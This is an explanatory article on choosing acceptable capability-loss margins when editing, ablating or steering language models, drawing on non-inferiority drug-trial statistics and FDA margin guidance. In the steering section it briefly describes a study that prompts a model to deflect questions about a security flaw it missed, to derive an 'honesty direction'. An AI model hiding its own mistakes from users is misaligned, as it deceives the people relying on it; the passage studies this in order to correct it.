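# How to set acceptable capability-loss margins when editing model behaviour

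## Editing a model and testing what it lost

Model editing means changing one behaviour of a trained AI model without retraining it. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called weights, whose values come from training. The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which combines its input with its own weights to produce intermediate results called activations. A developer who wants the model to update a fact, stop reciting copyrighted passages or report its mistakes honestly can rewrite some of the weights, remove some, or shift the activations while the model runs. These methods cost far less than retraining, but they can damage abilities the developer never meant to change, and testing only the edited behaviour will not reveal that damage.

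Developers therefore compare the edited model with a reference model, usually the same model before the edit, on abilities the edit was supposed to leave alone. The capability loss is the reference model's score minus the edited model's score. Some loss may be worth accepting for what the edit achieves, and the margin is the largest loss the developer declares tolerable. A generous margin allows real damage, but with a margin of zero the developer would have to prove that the edit had *improved* abilities it was never meant to change.

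### Three kinds of edit

The simplest weight change replaces a fact. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with outdated knowledge that answers "Donald Trump" when a user asks who is president of the United States. The edit makes it answer "Joe Biden". ROME, a well-known editing method, first finds a layer that appears to store the fact and then writes a new association into that layer's weights. An AI model can also do the editing. In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of two small image-and-text models that often repeated themselves until they ran out of room to answer, and told it only about this symptom. Astra traced the loops to the middle layers and changed the weights there, after which most of the loops disappeared and average accuracy rose.

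Ablation removes components instead of rewriting them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from reciting its training text. They split the weights of three late layers into components and ranked these by how sharply the model's average error changes when one of them is altered. They then deleted the lowest-ranked components, which the model used heavily for verbatim recitation. This reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model reproduced word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%.

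Steering leaves the weights alone and works on the activations. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, placed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios where it had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user then asked about it. They recorded the activations once under an instruction to report truthfully and once under an instruction to deflect. The direction that best separates the two sets of recordings serves as an "honesty direction", and the simplest form of steering adds it at one layer for every token (a word or piece of a word):

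h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the direction and α the strength of the shift. This uniform version lowered scores on tests of general ability more than two selective versions, which shift only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a threshold. The capability loss from an edit therefore depends on its design as well as its aim.

### Why the damage spreads

The same weights can serve several tasks, so an edit aimed at one can damage others. Merullo and colleagues tested the recitation edit on many other abilities. Logical reasoning retained 95–106% of its original score, and questions that could be answered from a supplied text retained 93–99%. Questions that the model had to answer from memory retained 74–86%, and arithmetic-heavy mathematics only 66–74%. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original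 but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A proposed explanation is that recall and arithmetic depend on narrow, specialised components of the kind the edit deleted. Some evidence supports this, since tasks that relied more on the deleted components also lost more.

For weight changes, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a more general mechanism. A layer with weights W turns an input x into an activation h = φ(Wx), where φ is a fixed function. An edit replaces W with W + ΔW, and that can shift h for any text that passes through the layer, including text that has nothing to do with the edited fact. The next step in the argument concerns how unevenly a layer uses its activation space. Along some directions activations vary a great deal, along others hardly at all; in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that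 Ren and colleagues list, the strongest direction carries millions of times the signal of the weakest. They measure the disturbance along direction k as

R = √n · |c| / σ

where c is the shift that the edit causes along that direction, n the number of sample inputs, and σ/√n the typical size of the signal there before the edit. When σ is tiny, a small shift can swamp the signal. Later layers then receive the distorted pattern as their input and carry it further.

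Ren and colleagues call this a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems an accurate description. They found that larger disturbance was associated with worse editing results, including worse preservation of unrelated answers, for ROME and a related method, MEMIT. They found no clear relation for a newer method, AlphaEdit.

Steering also has side effects, and it rarely changes only the behaviour the developer targeted. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model rate the output on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour measurably shifted about 22 to 33 others. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with roughly 0.007 when they steered in a random direction, so the effects are not just noise from disturbing the model. Many of the effects reflect a single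 trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, and a shift of that sort is not necessarily a loss of ability.

Gu and colleagues found that a single edit to under 1% of LLaMA-1 7B's weights cut its scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks they tried, though the model was old and the editing method crude. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two older methods destroyed a newer model's scores on three language tasks within 100 edits, while the paper's new method stayed within 1–2% of the unedited model after 500. The three tasks are simple classification exercises, so the result doesn't show what happened to harder skills. It still shows that heavy damage is avoidable and that a developer has to measure it after each edit.

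### Scores and the units of a loss

The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, or items, with a rule that marks each answer right or wrong. The score is the share of right answers. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) treats the items as a random sample from a wider population of similar tasks. On this view, the score estimates the model's accuracy on that population, and another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different score.

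The marking rule also affects the score, sometimes greatly. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the score for the same output on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A comparison between an edited model and its reference is of little use unless both answer the same items and are marked under the same rule.

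The recitation edit by Merullo and colleagues can illustrate three common ways to state a loss. The model's score on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. That is a loss of 7.6 percentage points. The edited model kept about 67% of its original score and lost about a third.

The third unit, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The edit raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, a ratio of 1.20.

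These units can lead to opposite decisions. A rule that allows a loss of up to ten points would accept the mathematics result, but a rule that requires the edited model to keep 90% of its original score would reject it. If the model had started at 90%, the same 7.6-point loss would have left it with almost 92% of its original score and satisfied both rules. "At most a 5% loss" is therefore ambiguous unless the unit is specified. Perplexity also averages over everything in the text. Mathematics lost a third of its score while the computer science part of the same exam stayed level (26.1% before, 26.3% after), and a perplexity ratio of 1.20 shows neither result.

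### The non-inferiority trial

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. A new drug with fewer side effects or a simpler dosing schedule may be worth having even if it works slightly less well than the established one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of tuberculosis prevention, where doctors might give up a little benefit for a regimen that patients find easier to follow. The doctors need to know whether the new treatment is, in the standard phrase, "not unacceptably worse".

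An ordinary trial cannot tell them. It starts from the null hypothesis that the two treatments are equal and looks for evidence against it. If the evidence does not come, the treatments may be equal, or the trial may have been too small to separate them. A non-inferiority trial turns the null hypothesis round: it starts from the assumption that the new treatment *is* worse, by at least the margin, and succeeds only if the data rule that out. The American regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), writes C for the effect of the established drug, T for that of the new one and M for the margin. With the reference model in the place of C and the edited model in the place of T, C − T is the capability loss, L:

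- Null hypothesis: L ≥ M. The edit costs at least as much as the margin.
- Alternative hypothesis: L < M. The edit costs less than the margin.

If a test only looks for a significant drop in capability, a developer can run too few items to detect one and report "no significant drop". If the developer must instead show that the loss is within the margin, the edit fails when there are too few items to reject the null hypothesis that the loss is larger.

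The analogy with drug trials is imperfect because those trials usually have a different aim. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes two aims. Usually a company wants to show that its drug beats no treatment, but giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so it shows this indirectly by comparing the drug with an established one. Sometimes it wants to show that the new drug keeps enough of the old one's benefit, which is closer to the question about an edited model. Researchers have already brought non-inferiority testing to computing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends it whenever a paper's claim amounts to "same accuracy, less energy", and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies it to differences in model accuracy.

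### Reading an interval against two lines

Such a test produces a confidence interval, a range of losses that are plausible given the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true loss in 95% of repetitions. We interpret the interval by comparing it with zero and with the margin. Schumi and Wittes list five possible outcomes, shown below as capability losses in percentage points with a margin of 3. Negative numbers are gains.

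| Interval for the loss | Against zero | Against the margin |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | Edited model is better | Non-inferior |
| −1 to 2 | No difference shown | Non-inferior |
| −1 to 5 | No difference shown | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 1.5 to 2.7 | Edited model is worse | Non-inferior |
| 1 to 5 | Edited model is worse | Non-inferiority not shown |

The third row is often mistaken for good news. The interval includes zero, so there is no significant drop, but it also includes a loss of five points. A loss can be both real and acceptable, as in the fourth row, where it is smaller than the loss the developer agreed to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, gives an example. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all four differences fell inside the ten-point margin that the benchmark's designers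 had adopted.

*NOLLI* used an equivalence test, the two-sided counterpart of the non-inferiority test. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −M and +M, so the data must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. Manufacturers of generic drugs need this because their product should do the same as the original. For most edits, a gain on an untouched ability is welcome or at least harmless, so the one-sided test fits better. An edit in the first row of the table would fail an equivalence test with a margin of three points, because its interval includes a gain of four points. That could matter to a developer who has promised users that nothing else about the model will change.

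### One edit, 1,000 items

Suppose a developer edits a model and tests it on 1,000 items before and after. The score falls from 70% to 69%. Since both models answered the same items, the developer can sort the items into a two-by-two table:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| **Reference model wrong** | 50 | 250 | 300 |
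| **Total** | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Sixty items went from right to wrong and fifty from wrong to right. The score fell by only one point, but the flip rate, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is correct, is 11%. This is close to the median of 12% that Singh found across 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions, which store the weights with less precision. The two scores were identical in 145 of those comparisons, yet some answers had still flipped in 128 of them. Compression is not a targeted edit, so these figures are only a rough guide to what an edit does, but in both cases flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score.

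To get the uncertainty, give each item the value +1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these values is the loss, (60 − 50)/1,000 = 0.01, or one point. Kübler and colleagues give the variance of a single item's value as the two flip probabilities added together, minus the square of their difference:

0.06 + 0.05 − (0.06 − 0.05)² = 0.1099

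Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0105, about 1.05 points. Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of items would give about 2.06 points, nearly twice as much. Pairing reduces the error because most items are easy for both models or hard for both, so the luck of drawing easy or hard items cancels out.

The two-sided 95% interval for the drop is 1 ± 1.96 × 1.05, which runs from a gain of about 1.05 points to a loss of 3.05. It includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant. If each of the 110 flips were equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, sixty or more would be harmful about one time in five.

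Only the upper end of the confidence interval matters when comparing the loss with the margin. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 1.05, or about 2.7 points. The edit therefore passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2, because a 2-point loss can't be ruled out.

The edit passes with a three-point margin only if we accept a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad edit. The FDA normally allows 2.5%, which means comparing the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval with the margin. That end is 3.05 points, so the edit would narrowly fail by the FDA's standard.

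The number of items that flip between right and wrong also matters. Suppose another edit also takes the score from 70% to 69%, but with only 15 items going from right to wrong and 5 going the other way. The standard error drops to about 0.45 points and the one-sided bound to about 1.7, so this edit passes the two-point margin. Its two-sided interval, from about 0.1 to 1.9 points, is also above zero, so its loss *is* statistically significant. Someone comparing only the scores could not distinguish the two edits, and checking only for significance would favour the one whose loss might be larger.

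Real comparisons at this scale look much the same. Singh compared two ways of compressing one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. 9.12% of items went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.24 to a gain of 1.34. Fan and colleagues also ran their final check on 1,000 paired items. They kept an edit only if it clearly reduced the loops and accuracy on those items went up. The edit in the worked example would have failed this rule because its score fell.

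So the same 1,000 pairs of answers can lead to a pass or a failure, depending on the margin. The edit would fail under the two-point margin used in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* but pass under *NOLLI*'s ten-point margin, even if the loss had been several times as large. Testing more items would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't establish how much loss is acceptable.

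## A fixed small percentage, set by convention

The simplest way to choose a margin is to pick a small round number, such as 5%, and apply it to every edit. Anyone can understand and check such a limit. If several research groups adopt the same one, their results become easier to compare, because an editing method can no longer look stronger just by doing more damage. The number also doesn't depend on the results, so a developer can announce it before testing and can't quietly loosen it afterwards. Without a margin fixed in advance, the developer in the worked example, with an upper bound of 2.7 points, would be tempted to choose three points after seeing that result.

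### Limits that researchers use

Researchers especially need a limit when they study unlearning, a kind of edit that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge. Stronger unlearning suppresses more of the target knowledge but also does more damage elsewhere. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) compares three unlearning methods, each with a setting that controls this trade-off. Deeb and Roger chose the setting so that accuracy on questions the model should still answer fell by at most 5% of the original model's accuracy. A model that started at 60% could therefore drop to 57%. Some captions give the limit only as "5%", without saying whether it is relative or in percentage points. Deeb and Roger also repeated the analysis with limits of 10%, 30% and 100% (no limit), which shows how much the results depend on the number. They used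 the limit to compare methods at a similar level of damage, not to decide whether a model is fit for release.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, set their limit in perplexity. They trained small language models further on 1,000 records and then used unlearning to try to remove the influence of 200 of them. The model after unlearning had to satisfy

R = perplexity after unlearning / perplexity before unlearning ≤ 1.10

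both on the records it was supposed to keep and on records from outside the extra training. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds, which vary the chance element in training, and required all three resulting models to pass. An average would have hidden failures: in one setting the averages met the limits for both perplexity and selective forgetting, but only one of the three models met both. Gulati and Wunder fixed their limits after exploratory work and before the runs that counted, and they call them engineering tolerances.

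*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering methods with three pass-or-fail gates. The utility gate allows average accuracy on general tests to fall by at most two percentage points. The other gates concern the behaviour the steering is meant to produce. For example, the model must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, and must keep at least 80% of that probability when someone rewords or encodes the question. The same cutoffs apply to every method and model. Ding and colleagues chose them by "qualitatively inspecting" results on development data, which they kept separate from the test data, so the cutoffs depend partly on their judgement of what was acceptable.

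Another convention sets a minimum score instead of a maximum loss. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discarded any steering setting at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks. Under that rule, a model that began at 99% could lose 19 points, while one that began at 81% could lose only one.

These rules compare the measured score directly with the limit, without allowing for sampling error. The edit in the worked example would satisfy the utility gate's two-point limit, even though it failed the non-inferiority test with a two-point margin.

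### A convention that works: MLPerf

The convention is best established in hardware testing. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* is an industry benchmark that measures how fast computer systems can run a trained model. Compressing the model can make it run faster but may reduce its accuracy, so the rules set a quality target for each task, often 99% or 99.9% of the accuracy of a full-precision reference model. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scores 76.46% at full precision, so a 99% target allows a loss of about 0.76 percentage points.

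All companies in the benchmark's "closed" division must run the same model on the same task, so 99% means the same score for everyone. The specification also fixes the input data and its preparation to keep comparisons fair (AIwire, 2025). The limit only has to stop a company from gaining speed by giving up accuracy that its competitors have kept, so it doesn't have to represent what users can tolerate.

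Language models must meet requirements for output length as well as accuracy. A system that summarises news articles with Llama 3.1 8B must write more than 90% as much text as the reference, presumably because it could otherwise finish sooner by writing less. For GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model added in the benchmark's v6.0 round, MLCommons (2026) ran the reference repeatedly to find reliable thresholds and published the targets as scores: 82.92% on competition mathematics, 74.95% on graduate-level science and 84.68% on coding. Average output length must stay within 10% of the reference. A system can still meet a score target if some answers change from right to wrong and as many others change from wrong to right.

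The stricter tier may slow inference very little. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026), a report on one vendor's chips, compared submissions for Llama 2 70B under both targets and found the same speed at 99.9% as at 99%. If that holds more widely, the looser target permits ten times the loss without any gain in speed. A margin set by convention can easily remain in use after engineers have learned to meet a stricter one.

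### The antibiotic steps

American drug regulators once used conventional margins too, and then gave them up. By the early 1990s antibiotics cured many infections so reliably that a new one had little chance of beating an old one, so companies tried to show that the two were equivalent. With the FDA's *Clinical Development and Labeling of Anti-Infective Drug Products* (1992), the agency tried to end the "confusion and frustration" that its shifting interpretations of trials had caused. It wanted a level playing field, and it tied the margin to the cure rate of whichever drug did better in the trial:

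| Cure rate of the better drug | Margin |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 10 points |
| 80–89% | 15 points |
| 70–79% | 20 points |

*The United States Food and Drug Administration and the End of Antibiotics* attributes these numbers to the size of trial they would require and denies that they had a scientific basis. Its source is a personal communication from the drug manufacturers' association, so the evidence is thin, but the arithmetic fits. If both drugs cure a share p of patients, the number needed in each group is roughly

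n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

where M is the margin, 1.96 corresponds to a 2.5% risk of passing a drug that is worse by the full margin, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. At a cure rate of 75%, a ten-point margin requires about 294 patients per group and a twenty-point margin only about 74.

By the same arithmetic, a developer editing a model with the worked example's 11% flip rate and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad edit needs about 270 items for an 80% chance of showing that a harmless edit stays within five points, and about 6,800 to show that it stays within one. A five-point limit may therefore reflect the size of the available benchmark more than the loss anyone can accept.

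The steps also lost the main advantage of a fixed number, because the margin depended on the cure rates observed in the trial and nobody knew it until the trial was over. If the data could rule out only losses above 12 points, for example, the new drug passed if the better of the two drugs had cured 89% of patients but failed if it had cured 91%.

A more serious fault was that the cure rate includes patients who would have recovered anyway. If 75% of patients recover from an infection untreated and 85% recover with the established drug, that drug's whole effect is ten points. The sliding scale would allow a margin of fifteen, so a new drug that does nothing could pass. In February 2001 the FDA announced that it no longer used the scale. It told companies to state and justify a margin in the trial plan, and pointed them to guidance on using historical evidence of the established drug's effect.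 In a later draft *Guidance for Industry* on antibacterial drugs, the agency thought that the available data would probably not support a non-inferiority trial with any margin for some infections, such as bacterial sinusitis and middle-ear infections. It also told companies to recheck the rationale for trials they had already finished.

Round numbers soon returned, and Pink Sheet's *Industry's Lesson On Non-Inferiority Margins In Anti-Infective Trials* reports that an FDA advisory panel recommended a 10% margin, "at least for now". According to *Reserve antibiotics*, regulators' margins for the main trials of new antibiotics still range from 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the infection, with a preference for 10. It warns that such margins could allow the approval of drugs that leave patients no better off, or worse off. The margins are similar to those used in 1992, but a company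 now has to justify the one it uses.

### What 5% means at different scores

A limit stated as a share of the original score runs in the opposite direction from the antibiotic steps, allowing the largest loss where the score is highest:

| Rule | Loss allowed from 80% | Loss allowed from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lose at most 5% of the original score | 4 points | 1.5 points |
| Lose at most 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
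| Keep 99% of the original score | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Keep 99.9% of the original score | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |

Whether the 5% rule is too lenient towards damage to strong abilities or weak ones depends on what one counts. If one counts mistakes, it is far more lenient towards damage to strong abilities. At 80% accuracy, it allows a loss of four points, which raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 24%, or a fifth more mistakes. At 30% accuracy, it allows a loss of 1.5 points, which raises the share from 70% to 71.5%, or only about 2% more mistakes.

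Now suppose the test is multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. The model at 30% is only five points above guessing, and losing 1.5 points removes 30% of those five. The model at 80% is 55 points above guessing and loses about 7% of them. Measured this way, the rule allows far more damage to the weaker ability. A limit in percentage points has the same problem, because losing two points removes a much larger share of the points above guessing at 30% than at 80%.

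None of the limits for edited models comes from a study of what users would notice or mind, though such studies are possible. *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results* describes a survey of 106 clinicians who read summaries of trials in which a shorter course of antibiotics had proved non-inferior on mortality. At a margin of 5%, 73% would accept the shorter course, compared with 79% at 10% and 44% at a larger margin. The clinicians evidently did not treat 5% as safer than 10%, but many did have a limit somewhere above 10%. Developers could put similar questions to people who rely on a model for a particular job, though the survey did not test whether the method works for models. The answers would probably vary with the job, since a small drop in arithmetic matters more to an accountant than to someone who uses the model to polish emails.

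### Why an arbitrary limit may still be worth having

Gulati and Wunder provide good evidence that an arbitrary limit, declared early, is still better than none. A common test of unlearning checks whether an observer can tell the deleted records from records the model never trained on, and treats a result near chance as success. In one series of seven settings, four looked successful by this test but failed the perplexity limit. In those four, average perplexity on the records the model should have kept was between 12.74 times and about 49 million times its earlier level. The models seemed to have forgotten the deleted records because unlearning had wrecked the models themselves. A limit of 10% caught this, but a limit of 900% would have too, so the result supports having a limit but not choosing 10% in particular.

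The benchmark results from Ding and colleagues include closer cases. They tested four steering methods, which differ in how they compute the direction to add to the activations. Averaging their published changes over four general tests gives these losses in percentage points, where negative numbers are gains:

| Steering method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.1 | −0.8 |
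| ITI | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| TopPC | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| PCA | 11.8 | 2.7 |

On the smaller model, any limit from zero to 4.9 points would pass CAA and reject the other three methods, so the exact number hardly matters. It matters much more on the larger model, where a limit of 1.5 points passes only CAA, a limit of two also passes ITI, and a limit of three passes all four. These figures are averages over eight steering targets, so the benchmark's result for a single target can differ. ITI passes the two-point limit on the larger model only when the four tests are averaged. It lost more than two points on three of them, so it would fail a rule that required every test to pass.

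Developers can also treat a well-known limit as an amount of damage they are free to cause. Deeb and Roger tuned the strength of unlearning to keep the damage within 5%, which is sensible when the aim is to compare methods at their best. A developer who does the same before a release has an incentive to allow as much damage as the limit permits, so more edits will end up close to it. Declaring the limit early still prevents the developer from changing it to suit the result, but it gives users no reason to think that an edit just within the limit is harmless.

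## A stated share of a measured effect

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a company first estimates the established drug's benefit from earlier trials and then states how much of that benefit the new drug may lose. The sliding scale for antibiotics did not take that benefit into account.

The guidance calls the two quantities M1 and M2. M1 is the whole effect that doctors can count on the established drug to have over placebo, an inactive treatment. If the new drug falls short of the established one by less than M1, it must work better than placebo. M2 is the most of that effect doctors would accept losing, and it is normally the margin the trial has to meet. M2 can never exceed M1, even if doctors think a larger difference wouldn't matter, because meeting a margin larger than M1 would not show that the new drug works at all.

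### From old trials to a margin

The calculation has four steps:

1. Pool all the trials that compared the established drug with placebo. Leaving out a disappointing trial without a very good reason makes the drug look better than it is.
2. Take the end of the 95% confidence interval closest to "no effect" as M1. The average result is too optimistic, because the true effect may well be smaller.
3. Reduce M1 if conditions have changed since those trials. The FDA advises against an automatic discount such as "take half" and wants specific concerns, with data where possible.
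4. Choose M2 by asking how much of M1 patients could afford to lose.

Streptokinase, for example, dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In pooled trials it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, became M1. The FDA judged that a new clot-dissolving drug should lose no more than half of that effect, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

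### Warfarin and ximelagatran

A harder case in the guidance involves warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors have to monitor patients' blood and keep adjusting the dose. AstraZeneca's ximelagatran came in a fixed dose and didn't need that monitoring, so it might have been worth having even if it worked slightly less well.

Six trials published between 1989 and 1993 compared warfarin with placebo. Patients on warfarin had fewer strokes and other dangerous clots in all six, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The pooled risk ratio was 0.361 (95% interval 0.248 to 0.527), which means the risk of these events on warfarin was about 36% of the risk on placebo.

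The cautious end, 0.527, corresponds to a 47% reduction in risk. A patient who switched from warfarin to something useless would lose that protection, and the risk would rise by a factor of

M1 = 1 / 0.527 ≈ 1.90

Halving this effect takes some care, because ratios multiply. Half of the effect is the factor that gives 1.90 when applied twice, which is the square root:

M2 = √1.898 ≈ 1.38

Halving the logarithm gives the same answer, because ln 1.898 is 0.641, half of that is 0.320, and e^0.320 is 1.38. Ximelagatran would therefore pass only if the data showed that it raised the event rate by less than 38% compared with warfarin.

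The trial itself, SPORTIF V, used a different margin. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005) reports that the trial had 3,922 patients and that the investigators decided in advance to tolerate up to 2 extra events per 100 patients a year. The event rate was 1.6% a year on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin.

| How the result is stated | Result | 95% interval | Margin | Outcome |
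|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in yearly rate | 0.45 points | −0.13 to 1.03 | 2.0 points (the trial's own) | Pass |
| Risk ratio | 1.39 | 0.91 to 2.12 | 1.38 (M2) | Fail |
| Risk ratio | 1.39 | 0.91 to 2.12 | 1.90 (M1) | Fail |

The same trial succeeded by its own standard but, by the guidance's standard, did not even show that ximelagatran was better than placebo. The guidance's interval for warfarin is a little wider than the usual formula would give from its stated standard error, but this doesn't change the result. The usual formula would raise M1 to 2.05 and M2 to 1.43, and the trial's upper limit of 2.12 would still exceed both.

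The two standards disagree so sharply because strokes had become rarer. Adding up the events in the six old trials gives about 6.5% a year on placebo and 2.4% on warfarin, a difference of 4.1 points, so a margin of 2 points looks like about half of warfarin's effect. In SPORTIF V, though, only 1.2% of patients on warfarin had an event each year. If warfarin still cut the risk to 36% of the untreated rate, a placebo group would have had a rate of about 3.3%, and warfarin's whole effect would have been 2.1 points. If it cut the risk only to the cautious figure of 52.7%, the whole effect would have been 1.1 points, and a drug that did nothing could have met the 2-point margin.

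FDA staff also called the margin too liberal, because a drug half as effective as warfarin might still pass, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA panel document notes concerns on Exanta safety and efficacy* (2004). (Exanta is ximelagatran's brand name.) BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004) reports that the agency's advisers then voted 11–1 and 10–1 that the company had not shown the benefits outweighed the risks for two long-term uses. The drug also had a safety problem. In SPORTIF V, 6% of the patients on ximelagatran had sharply raised levels of a liver enzyme, and one died of documented liver disease.

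The FDA rejected the drug. In *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority* (2006), the drug's defenders replied to critics who had repeated the agency's statistical arguments. They objected that this reasoning neglected a sister trial, SPORTIF III, and the pooled results. The objection has some merit, because the two trials together found almost identical rates, 1.62% a year on ximelagatran and 1.65% on warfarin. But patients and doctors in SPORTIF III knew who was taking which drug, so its result is more open to bias.

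### Whether the old effect still holds

Nobody in SPORTIF V took a placebo, so the trial could not measure how well warfarin was working in those patients. Any conclusion about ximelagatran's own benefit requires the constancy assumption that warfarin's effect in earlier studies holds under present conditions. If that effect has shrunk, M1 is too large and a bad drug can pass.

Medicine gives many reasons to doubt that an effect measured in the past still holds. ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA notes that nobody knows whether adding ACE inhibitors to those drugs would still reduce deaths.

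Whether an effect is constant also depends on how it is expressed. If a drug always prevents a quarter of treatment failures, it prevents 20 failures per 100 patients where 80% would fail on placebo, but only 5 where 20% would. The ratio is the same in both groups, but the difference in percentage points is four times as large in the first. A 20-point margin derived from the first group would be meaningless in the second. The FDA met this problem with clot-dissolving drugs because deaths among heart attack patients on placebo were falling over the years, so it switched from points to ratios for drugs that came after reteplase. That choice depends on experience with heart disease, so it doesn't show that ratios are more stable everywhere.

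Sometimes the method produces no margin. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In the largest, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo (10.9% against 9.7%). The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, but its confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, or no effect. M1 therefore cannot be set, and the FDA concludes that aspirin cannot be used as the established drug in a non-inferiority trial. It also says the largest trial should not be dropped just because its result differs from the others.

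In *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, Fleming (2008) writes that the established treatment's effect must be substantial, precisely estimated, and relevant to the setting of the new trial. Warfarin easily met the first two conditions, but the choice of a 2-point margin did not satisfy the third.

### One test instead of two

The method described so far, called the fixed-margin method, uses one confidence interval from the old trials to set the margin and another from the new trial to test against it. Each interval allows for chance error separately. Both estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction at once, so the combination is more cautious than it looks.

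The synthesis method puts the old and new data into a single test. With T and C as before and P for placebo, the new drug's effect over placebo is

T − P = (T − C) + (C − P)

The new trial gives T − C and the old trials give C − P. If their standard errors are S_new and S_old, the standard error of the sum is √(S_new² + S_old²). The fixed-margin method is equivalent to using S_new + S_old instead, which is always larger. To test whether the new drug keeps half of the old effect, one halves both C − P and S_old.

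For ximelagatran, the FDA calculates a test statistic of −0.79 with the synthesis method and −0.62 with the fixed margin. The drug needed −1.96 or lower to pass, so it failed under both methods. In closer cases, a drug can pass under the synthesis method but fail under the fixed margin, or the synthesis method can lead to the same conclusion with fewer patients.

The synthesis method makes this saving but lacks the fixed-margin method's extra caution, which offers some protection if the old effect has shrunk a little. It also gives only a share of the effect to preserve, not a margin in points or events, so doctors can't judge before the trial whether patients would accept the margin. The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all and allows the synthesis method for showing that it keeps enough of the old effect.

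### The dispute over M2

Industry statisticians accept the need for M1, but many object to M2. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, a response to a 2010 draft of the American guidance, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) argued that the standard should not depend on the design of the trial. A company that tests its drug against placebo only has to show that the drug works. A company that tests against an established drug, often because a placebo would be unethical, must also show that its own drug keeps a share of the established drug's effect. EFSPI argued that if patients need a certain level of benefit because a good treatment already exists, every new drug for that disease should have to provide it.

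EFSPI also called M2 subjective, because companies consult different medical advisers and so will arrive at different margins for the same disease. Setting M2 at half of M1 also means recruiting four times as many patients as a trial that uses M1 as its margin. EFSPI wanted the FDA to drop M2 and require only M1.

The FDA kept it because of the ethics of the trial. The established drug does something important, such as preventing death or permanent injury, so researchers can't ethically give patients a placebo. It would make little sense to protect patients in the trial from losing that benefit and then approve a drug that loses most of it for everyone else. The agency also cites a 1995 policy statement that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is dangerously contagious.

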